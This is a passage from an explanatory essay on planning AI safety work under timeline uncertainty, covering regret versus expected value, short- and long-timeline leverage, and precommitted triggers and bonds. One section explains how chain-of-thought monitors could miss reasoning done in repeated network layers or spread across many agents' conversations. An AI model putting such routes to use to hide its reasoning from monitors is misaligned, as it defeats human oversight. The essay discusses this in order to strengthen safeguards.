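| A crash programme is also possible, scoring 110, 20 and 0 | Hold a reserve | Spend now |

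The first two rows split the remaining probability equally between the other futures. In both cases, the plan with the highest expected value changes when the chance of a speed-up reaches about 56%. People who disagree about the exact chance can therefore still agree on a plan, as long as their estimates are all on the same side of 56%.

In the third row, the reserve scores only 10 if progress speeds up and 30 if the trend holds, because nobody releases the money. Spending evenly has the higher expected value if the chance of inaction exceeds one in six. Minimax regret does not depend on that chance, so the reserve's largest regret becomes 70 as soon as the planner lists inaction as a possible future, even if inaction is very unlikely.

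A planner using either rule would reject the crash programme in the last row, but including it switches the minimax regret choice from the reserve to spending now. This happens because the crash programme scores highly if progress speeds up, which increases the other plans' regret in that future. An option that the planner would reject anyway shouldn't change the choice between the others.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a common mistake. These two weaknesses are good reasons to agree, at least for anyone willing to state probabilities. Regret is still useful for finding the future in which a plan does worst. The planner can then ask how likely that future is and what preparing for it would require.

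### Dividing effort between short and long timelines

Funders and researchers face the same question when they choose what to work on. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from the research group Forethought, divides the question into the probability of each timeline and the good a given strategy would do on that timeline, which it calls leverage. If a short timeline has a 20% chance and a long one 80%, work that helps only on the short timeline needs four times the leverage to be as valuable as work that helps only on the long one.

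People who favour focusing on short timelines argue that these scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that both points are important, but argues that they leave out major considerations on the other side. The best strategy also depends on the timeline. Forethought expects detailed plans based on techniques that are ready now to matter most if time is short. Building an AI safety community in China is better suited to longer timelines, because it would probably take a long time and China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter then. Work on US government policy is useful on almost any timeline.

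Some work is useful whether the timeline is short or long. Researchers who prepare for a short timeline can move to other problems if it turns out to be long. But some slow projects have to start now, so not everyone should work on the short timeline first. Suppose an international inspection body takes five years to set up and the world will need it in six, while a monitoring tool takes nine months to build and a company will need it in two years. Work on the inspection body has to start within a year and work on the tool within 15 months, so the inspection body has the earlier start date even though its deadline is four years later.

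Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to be sure when AI will have transformative effects, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. According to Wiblin, who conducted the July interview, Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but Ord can't rule it out within nine months. Ord wants governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. The safeguard in the earlier example also takes nine months to build, so on Ord's view a team with a similar project shouldn't wait for more evidence.

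### Which safety work outlasts a training method

A new scaling law can also weaken a safeguard by changing how companies build models. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models reasoning in readable text, which Ord calls an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. He thinks research that made AI reasoning much more capable but unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done.

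Developers already have other ways to use more compute on a task. Tillman notes that a model can learn to run the same layers of its network repeatedly, or to divide work among many agents. Running layers repeatedly need not produce text, so a monitor that reads chains of thought could miss much of the reasoning. Many agents may produce far more text, and the important step could be spread across several conversations.

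Other safety work depends less on how a model became capable. Companies need to protect weights from theft and limit what a model can do on their computers, whether its abilities came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Incident response plans and trained outside evaluators should also stay useful. A more capable model may still defeat controls that stopped an earlier one, but companies can usually strengthen those controls without starting again.

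If there is a 20% chance each year that a new method makes a specialised safeguard useless, the chance that the safeguard still works after three years is only about half. Chain-of-thought monitoring is still worth funding, because it works on current models and most of its benefit comes early. But a plan that must hold for several years needs a second safeguard that doesn't depend on readable reasoning, and the company should start researching it while the monitor still works.

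Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, however AGI develops. They also want decision-makers to keep as many long-term options open as they can.

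### Overreaction, vague plans and broken promises

Planners who watch for every change in a trend can waste a lot of effort. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes people who give up projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which are often worse. These people treat the median forecast as a deadline, as if work finished later would have no value.

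Suppose project A produces nothing for two years and then 10 units of value a year, while project B produces 3 units a year from the start. The time available is two, four or eight years, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Project A has an expected value of 26 and project B about 14. If a new scaling result changes the probabilities to 55%, 25% and 20%, the median falls from four years to two. A plan based only on the median would then choose project B, because project A produces nothing in the first two years. But project A still has the higher expected value, 17 compared with about 11.

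This is a reason not to switch projects after every update, but a plan can still include triggers for switching. A planner can calculate in advance how far the probabilities would have to move before another project became better, and ignore smaller changes. It also makes sense to wait for a second measurement before making a decision that takes a lot of resources and is hard to reverse. A single worrying result may be enough to justify a step that takes few resources, such as starting to design a safeguard.

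Robust plans can also take a lot of resources. If signposts give warning too late, planners have to prepare for many futures that never happen. In the regret table, the reserve does 10 points worse than spending evenly if the trend holds, but better in the other two futures. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely each future is and how much better or worse the reserve does in it. Sometimes a planner should accept a plan that fails in an unlikely future.

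Vagueness is harder to detect, because hardly anyone objects to being flexible or keeping options open. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where experts and members of Congress discussed warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions the government could take. "Low-regret" is more accurate, since money and staff used for one action can't be used for another, but planners would still need to ask how low the regret is. A useful plan names the assumption that might fail, the measurement that would show it has failed, and the person who then has to act.

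Simulations can be just as vague despite their precise numbers, because analysts can test a plan only against futures that their model can produce. A simulation based only on pretraining compute would have missed reasoning models. Analysts can partly fix this by varying the pace of capability growth directly, as the safety-margin table does, without trying to list every possible cause.

The most serious problem is that a trigger does nothing unless somebody is required to act on it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies resist precise triggers. A published rule limits managers' discretion and weakens the company's position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Anthropic's training delay shows that a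 company may act without a trigger, but Amodei attributes the delay to a recent decision to raise the company's standards, and nobody outside could have held Anthropic to that decision beforehand.

Uncertainty about scaling laws also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies likewise don't know which capability level is dangerous, and they can't be sure how their competitors will respond when they get close to it.

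Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to specified scenarios. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would then be checked for gaps and conflicts. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act when the conditions they had set were met. Participants wouldn't need to agree on a forecast, because companies that expect very different rates of progress can still disclose what they would do once AI reaches a given level of capability.

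The bonds would have to be large. If acting on a trigger costs a company $2 billion and there is a 50% chance that the authorities would collect the bond, the bond has to exceed $4 billion for acting to be cheaper. Mengesha thinks transparency might substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments, since each company would know what the others had promised. The improvement needed depends on how often companies would otherwise ignore their triggers. In the regret example, where the chance of inaction is 25%, the registry would have to reduce it to below about 17% for the reserve to have the highest expected value again.
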